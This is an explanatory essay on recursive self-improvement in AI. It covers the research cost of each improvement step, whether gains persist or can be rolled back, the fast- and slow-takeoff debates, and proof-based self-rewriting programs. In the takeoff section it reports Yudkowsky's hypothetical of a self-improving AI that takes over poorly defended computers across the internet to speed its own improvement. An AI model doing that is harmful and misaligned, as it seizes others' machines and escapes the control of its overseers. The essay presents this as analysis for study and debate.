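# Recursive self-improvement in AI: what each further step costs, and whether its gains last

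## What an improvement step is, what it costs, and what it means to undo one

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn contribute more to building the next ones. People may still do much of the work. The process matters mainly because it could be fast. If each new system reduces the work needed to build the next, AI could advance faster than human researchers alone could push it. The speed depends on how much research and computing each further improvement takes, and on whether the gains last.

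Discussions of recursive self-improvement usually start from a passage in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by the mathematician I. J. Good, which Yampolskiy quotes in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines", and Good concluded that there "would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

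Good's conclusion needs a premise that the passage leaves unstated, that each machine improves on the last by enough to keep the sequence going. A program can improve itself and still run out of improvements to make. Yampolskiy's example is an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, when a programmer runs it on its own source code. As an illustration, the first pass might make the compiler 20 per cent more efficient and the next pass 3 per cent, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain. A program can therefore get better at its job without getting any better at finding improvements.

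### What there is to improve

An improvement step is one change to an AI system or its training method that makes the system, or its successor, more capable. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists six ways in which AI could contribute such changes, and they fall into four layers:

- The scaffold is the code around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Changing it is ordinary software editing, such as adding a rule that the model must run its tests before it answers.
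- The weights are the learned numbers inside the model. Further training on solved mathematics problems, for instance, alters them.
- The training method is the recipe that produces the weights. A better recipe benefits the next model and leaves the existing one as it was.
- Chips are the processors on which all of this runs, and improving them means improving either their design or the machinery that makes them.

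How long one loop takes depends on the layer. Ord puts it at seconds for a scaffold and months for pretraining, the initial training run that gives a model most of its general ability. A successor to the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips would take decades. But the quick loops change only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. Ord expects, from judgement rather than experiment, that an agent that kept redesigning its own scaffold but not the model inside it would make some gains and then stall.

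Yampolskiy doesn't count buying more hardware as recursive improvement, because extra memory makes a system faster without making it better at improving itself. For a memory upgrade to count, the system would have to engineer a new and faster kind of memory. This exclusion is easy to forget when reading a chart of rising AI capability, since purchased computing and better methods both raise the line.

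### The units

Much of the recent modelling expresses gains as algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the training compute needed to reach a given capability halves. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give the example of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The training time needed to match its performance at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about nine and a half doublings, one every nine months. However, GPT-2 is a small and old target, and Cunningham and colleagues say that a fuller account would include practical capabilities and how gains vary with model size.

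Training compute is used to train the final model, and experimental compute is used to try out ideas beforehand. Experimental compute is much larger. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Most of the compute used for an improvement therefore goes into finding it.

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input, with other inputs held fixed. If one per cent more researchers produce half a per cent more improvements a month, the elasticity is 0.5. If that figure holds over a wide range, doubling the number of researchers would raise output by only about 41 per cent (2^0.5 ≈ 1.41).

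Returns to research (*r*) is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If efficiency doubles twice when cumulative research doubles, *r* is 2. Reaching *n* doublings of efficiency takes total research proportional to 2^(n/r), so each doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. That is 41 per cent more when *r* is 2, twice as much when *r* is 1, and four times as much when *r* is 0.5. Improvements therefore get harder at every value of *r*. It is an open question whether the difficulty grows faster than the improvements increase research capacity.

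### Effort, money and calendar time

"Cost" can mean three quite different things here, and a step can become cheaper in one sense while becoming dearer in another.

Cunningham and colleagues define research effort as the combined quantity of human researchers, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI research assistants. Spending is that quantity multiplied by its price, so they calculate growth in effort from a company's accounts by adjusting growth in spending for price changes. If a laboratory spends 50 per cent more than last year while its inputs become 20 per cent cheaper, its research effort has grown by almost 90 per cent. No standard price index fits the purpose, because the price of compute falls quickly and researchers' wages do not.

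Calendar time doesn't closely follow either of the other two. A new training method helps with research only after somebody has tested it, trained a model with it and put that model to work. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) builds this delay into a mathematical model and finds that it limits how fast gains can grow. If a small gain comes back 1.5 times as large after each six-month development cycle, extra staff and chips cannot push its growth past 2.25 times a year (1.5 × 1.5). Faster growth requires a shorter cycle or a larger multiple per cycle.

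### Harder steps and faster progress

Progress can speed up even when each step needs more work than the last. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, October 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, explains how. It counts the work a system must do to reach a given result. A system with good "grasp" of a task gets there with little work, while one with poor grasp may still get there by "grind", which takes a great deal of work.

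Progress speeds up in calendar time whenever the resources applied to research grow faster than the work each step requires. More contributors can work in parallel, and shared tools keep them from repeating one another's work. Sunehag cites GitHub, the main host for shared software code, which reported 7.38 billion commits (saved changes to code) in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Many commits improve nothing, but their growth suggests how quickly the pool of work available for training and building AI systems can expand.

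Work can also shift from people to machines. If a project can supply human and machine work at fixed rates, a step takes at least as long as the slower of the two. Suppose a step needs 1,000 human hours and 200 machine units, and the project can supply 100 of each per week. The people need ten weeks and the machines two, so the step takes ten weeks if both can work at the same time throughout. With a better AI system, the next step needs only 300 human hours but 600 machine units, so it takes six weeks. Progress has accelerated even though machine work has tripled, because human time was the constraint. Machine work is now the constraint, so reducing human hours further would not shorten the step.

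Sunehag's criterion for recursive gain has two conditions, and faster progress of this kind does not by itself meet both. The existing system must help to produce its successor. The successor must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work than the existing system would need, or a larger improvement with the same resources and information. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue along a chain of systems, all judged by the same rules. Each improvement is judged relative to the system that made it, because a better system will reach any fixed score more easily even if it is no better at making improvements.

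Sunehag shows that a simple program can meet the criterion. The program searches an unsorted catalogue of all sixteen four-digit binary words. To find a word, it splits the entries by one digit after another, and it keeps both groups from every split so later searches can start from an already separated group. Each of four successive rounds makes two more words quick to find, and the rounds take 735, 598, 525 and 484 instructions. So a machine that nobody would call intelligent can make recursive gains, but those gains are finite. If a given improvement takes 1,000 counted operations and each successor saves at least one, the savings can continue for at most 999 successors. After that, the chain needs larger improvements or new information to continue.

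The criterion is stricter than what people usually mean when they talk about AI accelerating AI research, and whether a system meets it depends on what one counts. In the example of the two research steps above, the second system needs fewer human hours but more machine work. Anyone claiming recursive gain for a real laboratory would have to say whether human hours or machine work had fallen.

### Keeping, moving and undoing a gain

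Whether a gain lasts is really several questions, and ordinary software offers an example of each.

Retention is whether a system keeps an earlier gain after later changes. For example, a developer makes a shop's search page load faster, but months later a colleague adds a feature that slows it down, and nobody notices. In Sunehag's formal version, a capability persists if the system can still reach the same result after a given set of disturbances, within a work budget that includes any repairs. Upkeep is worthwhile only when it takes less work than the expected repairs. If there is a 5 per cent chance each month of losing something that takes 40 hours to rebuild, spending more than two hours a month on upkeep is wasteful, other things being equal. Retention is also hard to judge from a single score in systems meant to do many things because, as Yampolskiy points out, a gain in one area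 may come with a loss in another.

Transfer is whether a gain holds on another model, task or scale. For example, a programmer might double a program's speed by arranging its data to suit one processor, but lose the advantage on a different processor. Gains in AI training also depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite research estimating that pretraining efficiency improves by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 for the largest. Burtsev's model includes a term for the share of a potential gain that makes it through the whole development process into the successor system. That share may be very small even for a highly autonomous AI agent, if its code fails evaluation or never goes into the next model.

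In a rollback, people deliberately return to an earlier version or a lower level of capability. Suppose a team finds that a new release of a software library gives wrong answers, and restores last month's release from a backup. Copying the old files takes minutes, but repairing everything that other people have since built on the new release may take weeks. Sunehag analyses what it takes to replace a component that other tools rely on. If those tools depend on many separate responses that no shorter program could regenerate, the work of making a compatible replacement grows in proportion to the number of responses. The same reasoning should apply to going backwards, so that a rollback takes more work the longer people wait.

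Undoing a step can also make the next one take more work again. In the catalogue example, reversing the first split of the first round raises the second round from 598 instructions back to 735. But restoring a saved copy of either the older or the newer version can take far less work than creating the original did, so a rollback may not last long if other people still have copies of the newer version.

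### Automation, acceleration and explosion

In a single sentence, Good argued that machines able to design machines would lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish full automation of research from self-sustaining acceleration. Full automation becomes possible when AI can, without human help, make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. Companies might still employ people then, because of regulation or slow adoption. Acceleration is self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour or computing supplied from outside. In their basic model, this requires each one per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency to raise the rate of further gains by more than one per cent.

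Progress could slow down even in a laboratory staffed entirely by AI, if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than its researchers' ability or if it ran short of computing for experiments. Progress could also accelerate without full automation. Burtsev notes that people can remain in the loop without losing much of the gain, so long as they evaluate and adopt the AI's contributions efficiently.

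An intelligence explosion is an even stronger claim, though writers differ over how strong. The term commonly means a rapid rise in capability driven by AI improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues define it as capability reaching infinity in finite time, which Ord calls singular growth. Ord retells a simple model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers run on the chips they improve. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year and the next six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This only works if the cycles shrink towards zero. If every cycle takes at least a week, only finitely many fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount, so singular growth is impossible however large the individual gains. Growth can still be extremely fast. A measure that rises by 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the month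 after is accelerating sharply, but it would not reach infinity on any date if that pattern continued. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects literal infinity.

People have used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for most of these claims. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in a research note that some people apply it to any feedback from AI into AI development and others only to growth faster than exponential, while a third usage requires full autonomy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes "full" recursive self-improvement as systems that can build their own successors entirely, a stage beyond the coding agents that now work alongside Anthropic's staff. People who agree on all the facts can therefore still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

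To tell whether a self-improvement loop's gains are compounding or fading, researchers need to measure, over several development cycles, how much each gain adds to later research and how much harder the next gain has become. The speed of progress is not enough to go on. In Burtsev's model, money and staff can produce rapid progress even when gains fade from one cycle to the next, and gains that have begun to compound can at first look like ordinary growth.

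## The arguments for a fast and for a slow takeoff

Takeoff is the rise from roughly human-level AI to AI that is far more capable. People argued about its speed for decades before any AI could do useful AI research, so they reasoned from the evolution of the brain, the growth of economies and the history of computer chips. Most of their arguments depend on a claim about the resources the next improvement will require.

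People debating takeoff often conflate speed, continuity and concentration. Speed is how long the rise in capability takes. Continuity is whether capability passes through every level or skips some. Concentration is whether one project gets far ahead of all the others.

A takeoff can be fast without any jump. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) describes a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. The curve becomes extremely steep, but it has no gaps. A jump can also happen in a slow takeoff. One clever idea might give developers five years' worth of progress overnight, before they return to their usual pace. Unlike a jump, a steep but unbroken rise gives people some warning, though perhaps only weeks of it, because a weaker system always comes first.

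Writers define the speeds differently. Bostrom calls a takeoff "fast" if it takes minutes, hours or days, and "moderate" if it takes months or years. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, a reference page on a forum that hosted much of the debate, describes a "soft" takeoff as one that lasts years or decades.

### Reinvested intelligence

The best-known argument for a fast takeoff comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. In a blog post, Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, reasoned roughly as follows:

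1. Natural selection put a fairly constant pressure on the brains of human ancestors, and those brains improved at a steady or slightly accelerating rate. Human brains, which hardly changed, then produced roughly exponential growth in knowledge.
2. An AI that rewrites its own thinking algorithms changes the thing that does the improving, so each gain goes back into the search for the next.
3. Reinvestment of this kind either dies out, because improvements fail to yield further improvements, or runs away.
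4. A gradual rise would need a law of diminishing returns with exactly the right shape, which is unlikely.
5. Self-improving AI will therefore either stall or take off very quickly.

Yudkowsky called the narrow range in the fourth step the "soft takeoff keyhole". His own illustration shows a weakness in the argument. He compares an investor who spends the interest on a bond with one who uses it to buy more bonds. The second investor's wealth grows exponentially, but at 5 per cent a year it still takes 14 years to double. One reader objected in the comments that the growth rate could take any value, so no line separates fast from slow. Improvement could also continue without either stalling or exploding. If an AI's rate of improvement rose with the square root of its ability, its ability would grow with the square of time.

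Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he meant human timescales. He argued that possible speeds of improvement cover an enormous range, and people would experience only a small part of it as gradual, so most self-improving AIs would look either stuck or explosive. This is a better argument, but it assumes that nothing holds the AI to human speeds. Another reader pointed out that human speeds will limit it at least at first, because people will do most of the work of improving AI for years and AI will depend on a human economy for its parts. A process that starts at human speed has to pass through the gradual range before it can go faster, and how long it stays there depends on how much each improvement adds.

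Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, put the question in those terms, using the example of the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's reaction grows if *k*, the average number of neutrons that result from each neutron, is above 1, and dies away if it is below 1. The Chicago reactor reached a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It was that slow only because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late, from the decay of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached the same *k*, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on both the size of the return and the delay before it arrives, as it does in Burtsev's model of development cycles.

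For AI, Yudkowsky described three cases. With *k* below 1 there is a "fizzle": people can build machines as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of them achieve little more than one, because the easy discoveries have gone. With *k* slightly above 1, AI speeds up the whole economy by degrees. With *k* far above 1 and short delays, one system improves itself explosively. He expected the explosive case, for which an AI must be able to:

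- do better computer science than the people who designed it;
- make large gains with computing that it already has or can quickly obtain, without waiting for new chip factories;
- go on reinvesting those gains until it is far ahead of humans.

Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. Large gains in thinking therefore did not need exponentially more search or hardware. An AI should do better than evolution if it can immediately use each gain to make further improvements, which evolution could not do. Yudkowsky adds that people are bad at many simple mental tasks, which suggests plenty of room for improvement above the human level.

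This is real evidence against one version of the fizzle, in which every step up in intelligence needs many times more computing than the last. But it is weak evidence about what happens above the human level, and Yudkowsky concedes that the fossil record is hard to quantify and that different things are hard for evolution and for engineers. He also raises the good objection that people reached the Moon partly because language and writing let knowledge accumulate, and that a species can learn to accumulate knowledge only once. He replies that humans may be barely past that threshold, and that AIs that could copy whole skills to one another would be much further past it.

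The assumption of short delays looks weaker now than it did in 2008. A reader of *Hard Takeoff* predicted that a working AI would have a small, already well-optimised core of code, and that its mind would consist mostly of learned coefficients it could not easily reorganise. That is a fair description of today's large language models. A second reader answered that an AI has no need to edit itself if it can build a better successor. That is correct, but the successor would need a training run, and according to Ord the pretraining loop takes months. Training runs would slow self-improvement as the late neutrons slowed the chain reaction in Chicago. Gains could still compound, but more slowly than in software that rewrites itself while running.

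### What a gain in intelligence buys

The philosopher Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, defends an argument, first published in 2010, that needs much less machinery than Yudkowsky's:

1. People will build an AI somewhat more intelligent than themselves.
2. An increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.
3. Each generation can therefore improve on itself by at least as large a proportion as the last one did.
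4. If the generations follow one another quickly, AI will soon be far beyond human intelligence.

The second premise, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is about how hard each further gain is to achieve. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, intelligence reaches a thousand times its starting level after 73 generations. If each percentage gain is instead nine-tenths of the previous one (10 per cent, then 9, then 8.1), intelligence levels off at about 2.65 times its starting level. The two cases would be hard to tell apart over the first few generations.

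The thesis also does not specify how long a generation takes. 73 generations would take 17 months at a week each, or more than 36 years at six months each.

In support of the thesis, Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person. He argues that a modest difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that the example comes from the first years of computing, before people had used up the easy ideas, so it can't show that the pattern will last through many rounds of improvement. He also objects that it substitutes design ability for intelligence, since some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than he was but did not design computers.

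Chalmers can avoid the second problem by replacing "intelligence" with "design ability" throughout, but then Turing's machines are no longer an example, because it isn't obvious that they could design anything. He can answer the first objection more successfully by dropping the word "always", since his conclusion only needs proportionality to hold until AI is well beyond human level. Turing is still the only evidence for this more modest claim.

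Bostrom's version, from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), makes the cost explicit. Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. The speed of improvement is the first divided by the second:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Recalcitrance is in effect the effort needed for the next improvement, and the speed of takeoff depends on how it changes as intelligence grows. Suppose the AI does the design work itself, so that doubling its intelligence doubles the optimization power. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance halves with each doubling of intelligence, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time, as in Solomonoff's model.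 If recalcitrance doubles with each doubling of intelligence, it cancels the gain in optimization power, and intelligence grows linearly.

Bostrom's case for falling recalcitrance rests partly on the history of computing. He supposes that a system's capacity has doubled every 18 months, roughly in line with chip and software progress, while the effort spent on it stayed about the same. Recalcitrance must then have fallen as capacity rose. Thorstad replies that effort increased, citing economists who found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014 and that a huge increase in labour and capital made up the difference. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* raises a similar doubt. In many industries costs fall as cumulative production rises, so faster progress may reflect more effort rather than easier problems.

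I think Thorstad is right about the chips, but chips were only part of Bostrom's trend.

The semiconductor figures don't measure how much effort it has taken over time to improve algorithms or get more data. Bostrom also gives five reasons to expect low recalcitrance that do not depend on any trend. Developers could simplify and speed up the first computer emulation of a human brain, train AI on much more text, or run it on more hardware. A single software insight might produce superintelligence, or AI might become good enough at general reasoning to work on its own design. Thorstad accepts that emulations, data and hardware would bring improvements, but sees no reason to think the improvements would continue for long. He thinks the other two suggestions only restate the hope that an explosion will happen.

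### Many small innovations

The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky in 2008 in a series of blog posts that later became a book. Hanson expected AI to arrive the way earlier economic revolutions did. As Alexander summarizes this view in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, many people invent and improve many technologies, and each becomes a starting point for others, as mechanical gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway.

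Yudkowsky sets out the opposing case at some length, although Hanson had not confirmed that the summary was fair:

1. Progress in computing comes from a great many contributors, and no single one of them supplies more than a tiny fraction.
2. Successful AI systems will come to resemble one another, so an improvement to one will work in others.
3. An innovator gains more by selling an improvement to everybody than by keeping it, just as a novelist sells a book to thousands of readers instead of locking it in a drawer.
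4. Each AI will therefore get most of its improvements from outside, and projects that fall behind can catch up cheaply.
5. Growth will speed up across the whole economy, without one system leaving the rest behind.

Hanson's argument is mainly about concentration. He predicted that the world economy would come to double every month to every year, compared with about every fifteen years when he wrote. A fast takeoff could easily happen in a world growing at that rate.

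Yudkowsky's reply starts from the same observation about sharing. China grows faster than Australia because it can import knowledge that others have produced. Chimpanzees never caught up with humans because no human gene for a better brain ever reached them. Whether AI projects are more like countries or species depends on whether improvements transfer between them. If AI designs differ greatly, or the leading projects keep their methods secret, a lead can grow. Yudkowsky imagines a project that is seven days ahead of its nearest rival when progress becomes so explosive that seven days is an enormous gap. But he admits that open-source chess programs improved faster because their developers shared algorithms, and that this moved him some way towards Hanson's position.

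Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much adding more minds would achieve. Hanson had modelled an economy full of copied human minds running on computers. Yudkowsky thought the model left out the most important possibilities, since faster, larger or better-designed minds should achieve more than extra minds of the same kind. He argued that no number of chimpanzees can do a human's intellectual work. Hanson replied that every model leaves out something important, and that he did not consider a factor negligible just because he had left it out. He preferred to model human minds because there was plenty of data about them.

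The value of running more copies of an AI is still in dispute. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a paper co-written by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, assumes that twice as much computing supports about twice as much AI research labour. A reader of the draft objected that running two copies of an AI is not like hiring two people, because the copies have the same ideas and blind spots. The paper's first author replied that a laboratory hiring more engineers has to settle for less and less talented ones, whereas every copy of an imaginary researcher called Ava would be as good as the original, and the copies could learn different things. The reader accepted this for a few copies but expected a company staffed entirely by Avas to suffer from groupthink. Neither offered measurements, but an experiment could compare many copies of one AI with a more varied group on the same research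 problems.

### A worse self-improver comes first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined a slow takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even a slow takeoff would be the fastest economic growth in history, and many people would call it an explosion.

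His argument for expecting it runs roughly like this:

1. Many people are trying to build AI that is useful, including for AI research.
2. Before anybody builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, somebody will build one that is somewhat worse at it.
3. People will put the worse one to work, and it will already speed up research and the economy.
4. The world will therefore change a great deal before the most capable systems arrive.

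Human evolution is the obvious counterexample to gradual progress. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, but humans have far more advanced technology, including a space programme. *Hard Takeoff* suggests that general intelligence may become far more powerful once the last component is added. Christiano replied that evolution was not trying to make chimpanzees good at technology. AI developers do aim at usefulness, so they are less likely to leave an easy and enormous improvement until the end.

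Yudkowsky describes other ways a jump could happen. In one, an AI running on a thousand processors works out that its planned improvements will take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents many more. He guesses that 10,000 times the computing power might make it only ten times as fast at improving itself, but that would still cut fifty years to five. Each later improvement would also run on far more hardware. In another, the AI becomes able to do AI theory as well as human researchers, and starts to redesign the whole process that produced it.

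The slow AI in the internet example is itself a somewhat worse self-improver, so Christiano's second premise can be true while his conclusion is false. The worse system might arrive ten years before the better one, or ten weeks. To conclude that the economy would have time to double in between, he must also assume that the steps between the two systems take substantial research, computing or time. His point about competition gives that assumption some support, because it makes large neglected gains less likely, but it doesn't establish how long the interval would be.

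World output also lags behind AI capability, because businesses take time to adopt new tools and factories take time to build. Capability could rise steadily for several years inside a few laboratories while output barely moved, and then output could double within one year. Under Christiano's definition, that would be a fast takeoff, even though people would have had years of warning from the technology's progress.

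He and Yudkowsky later discussed their differences at length. According to *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, an account of the published dialogues, the participants tended to talk past each other and struggled to find predictions that would test their views.

### Loops that level off

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, rejected the idea of an explosion more completely in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence is always adapted to particular problems, and that a brain achieves little without a suitable body, environment and culture. Most of what people can do depends on tools and knowledge that civilisation has accumulated. No individual human has designed an intelligence greater than their own, so he didn't expect a single AI slightly cleverer than a human to do so either. Civilisation already improves itself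 recursively, through science for example, and Chollet thought its progress was roughly linear because each advance makes the next one harder.

Chollet's point about civilisation is a serious objection to Yudkowsky's lone AI in a basement, but a weaker one to a large population of AIs with access to the same books, software and laboratories that people use. Yudkowsky replies to the comparison with science that scientists have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in better brains. The loops Chollet describes have all run with one important part, the human brain, held fixed.

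*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay written when GPT-4 was among the best models available, gives an example of a feedback loop that fails to take off. A manufacturer spends $5 million on developing a process that saves it $300,000 a year. The research takes more than 16 years to pay for itself, so the savings cannot fund an accelerating series of improvements. Teachers train other teachers, and better chips run the software that designs chips, yet neither loop has produced runaway growth. The essay concludes that every feedback loop eventually meets a limit.

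That is probably true, but the limit could still be very high. World population, an example from Thorstad, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A model published in 1960 predicted it would reach infinity in 2026, while current projections have it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. Extending the curve forever was badly wrong, but the population still multiplied several times before its growth slowed. An AI that levelled off at a thousand times human ability would also have reached a limit. Yudkowsky argues in *Hard Takeoff* that physical limits do not affect his prediction if they are far above the level of the human brain.

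Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis has five parts, including physical limits and the growing difficulty of finding ideas. He argues that good ideas run out because of the problem itself, regardless of who works on it, so replacing human researchers with AI doesn't remove the difficulty, though AI may still improve faster than the difficulty grows.

He also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the remaining tenth cannot speed up, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. This is a strong argument against unlimited acceleration, but a tenfold speedup would still fit a decade of progress into a year.

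Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing behind it. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing brought only linear gains in performance. *Hard Takeoff* anticipates part of this argument. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, searched through enormous numbers of moves, while Kasparov relied on patterns, and Yudkowsky expected a better method to get more from the same computing. Whether gains look linear also depends on the scale used to measure them. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a linear gain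 in rating is an exponential gain in odds.

Finally, Thorstad argues that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. He thinks the arguments of Chalmers and Bostrom do not come close to establishing that growth will keep accelerating until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Yudkowsky's answer to this kind of objection is that anybody who expects a gradual rise is also making a prediction about the returns to better AI, and should have to support it. *Rebooting the Singularity* separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. It defends both, but argues that the weak version has much better support and would be nearly as worrying for AI safety. If so, a reader could accept most of Thorstad's paper and still expect a dangerously rapid takeoff.

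### Cost and vocabulary

Several of these disagreements are about facts that somebody could measure, at least roughly.

| Premise about cost | Who relies on it | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Each improvement adds enough research ability to cover the higher price of the next | Chalmers, Bostrom, Yudkowsky | Research effort per improvement, followed over several generations |
| Large gains need no new chips or long training runs | Yudkowsky | How far an AI can improve on fixed hardware, and how long each cycle takes |
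| Improvements work in rival systems | Hanson | Whether a method that helps one developer's model also helps another's |
| The steps between a mediocre and an excellent self-improver take years | Christiano | The time between successive levels of AI research ability |
| Some essential part of the process cannot speed up | Thorstad | Which tasks still take as long after AI has taken over the rest |

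*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* suggests comparing the pace of improvement with the growth in research spending. If capability keeps rising only because spending rises exponentially, that counts against a self-sustaining loop, since spending cannot grow like that forever. The essay also recommends watching whether AI moves from routine coding to designing new training methods, whether models still depend on human data, and whether running them still costs less than employing human researchers.

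Other disagreements are about what to call a given rate of growth, and no amount of measurement would settle them. Suppose that AI capability doubles every two years for twenty years, and that world output doubles over four years and later within one. Christiano would call this a slow takeoff. Hanson could call it another economic revolution. A layperson living through it would probably call it an explosion, but Thorstad considers a doubling every two years too slow to count as the intelligence explosion he argues against, although it would multiply intelligence about a thousandfold over the twenty years.

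## What can be proved about programs that rewrite themselves

Chalmers, Bostrom and Yudkowsky all assume in their arguments that a machine can tell which of its possible successors is better. Computer scientists have studied this assumption by proving theorems about idealised programs. These theorems apply to real AI only where it meets their assumptions, which it often doesn't.

### A rewrite must come with a proof

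The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. It works like this:

1. The machine starts with ordinary software for acting in the world, such as a program that steers a robot. This software need not be any good. A proof searcher runs alongside it.
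2. The initial code includes axioms that describe the hardware, the code itself and what the designers know about the environment. They also define a utility function, typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.
3. The searcher tries out short programs that write proofs. These programs can add only axioms, direct observations of the machine's own state and valid deductions, so no faulty step can enter a proof.
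4. The searcher looks for a candidate rewrite together with a proof that running it at a stated time gives higher utility than leaving the code alone.
5. If it finds one before the stated time has passed, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace anything, including the proof searcher.

The theorem that the searcher needs has the form

utility(switch at time *t*) > utility(do not switch at time *t*)

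If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps searching, so the value of not switching includes everything the search might find later. Suppose a rewrite would gain 10 units of utility but erase the proof searcher, while another hour of searching would use up 1 unit and lead to a rewrite worth 50. Waiting would gain 49 units and switching now only 10, so the machine cannot prove that it should switch. Schmidhuber calls every rewrite that passes this test globally optimal, because it beats waiting for any alternative that the existing searcher could produce. The new program need not be the best possible one, since the machine ignores a better rewrite if it cannot prove the benefit in the time and memory it has.

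The rule also protects earlier gains if the machine's axioms are true. The machine could not then prove that it should make a rewrite that sped it up today but crippled its search tomorrow, because that rewrite would lower its expected lifetime utility. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes only that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they don't lead to a contradiction. Consistency alone does not prevent harmful rewrites, because consistent axioms can be false. For example, a machine whose axioms wrongly described its memory as faultless might prove that it should delete its backups to save space. If the axioms were inconsistent, the machine could prove anything, so the rule would not block any rewrite.

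### The price of a proof

Schmidhuber's searcher gives the most time to the shortest proof-writing programs. If the programming language has *K* instructions, a program of length *L* gets a *K*^(−L) share of the time. Finding a program that needs *f* steps to write its proof then takes roughly *f* × *K*^L steps at worst. For any given program *K*^L is a constant, so the search is as efficient as possible by the usual standards of computing theory.

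However, the constant can be enormous. Suppose the language has 16 instructions and the right program is 20 instructions long and runs for 1,000 steps. The search could take about 10^27 steps, or nearly 40 years on a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second. If the program were one instruction longer, the search could take more than 600 years. Yampolskiy considers this kind of search infeasible in practice, although it is optimal in theory.

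A Gödel machine could make its own search for proofs faster. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worthwhile, since the change takes almost no time compared with the machine's lifetime. The searcher can also spend half its time on extensions of proof-writing programs that have already worked, so later rewrites may take less search than the first. But the machine has to find its first proof before it gets either benefit.

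Some useful rewrites cannot be proved useful. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. Schmidhuber replies that Rice's theorem covers infinite classes of programs and inputs, whereas a real machine encounters a limited number of events in its lifetime. This is fair, but a proof about a modern AI system would also need axioms describing the data it will encounter and what its billions of weights will do with that data, and nobody has such axioms. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later system that edits its own code, uses tests instead of proofs.

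### Trusting a successor's proofs

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) asked whether an agent that relies on proofs could approve a successor much like itself, which could then approve another, and so on, like repeating tiles on a floor. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb is an obstacle to the simplest way of setting this up.

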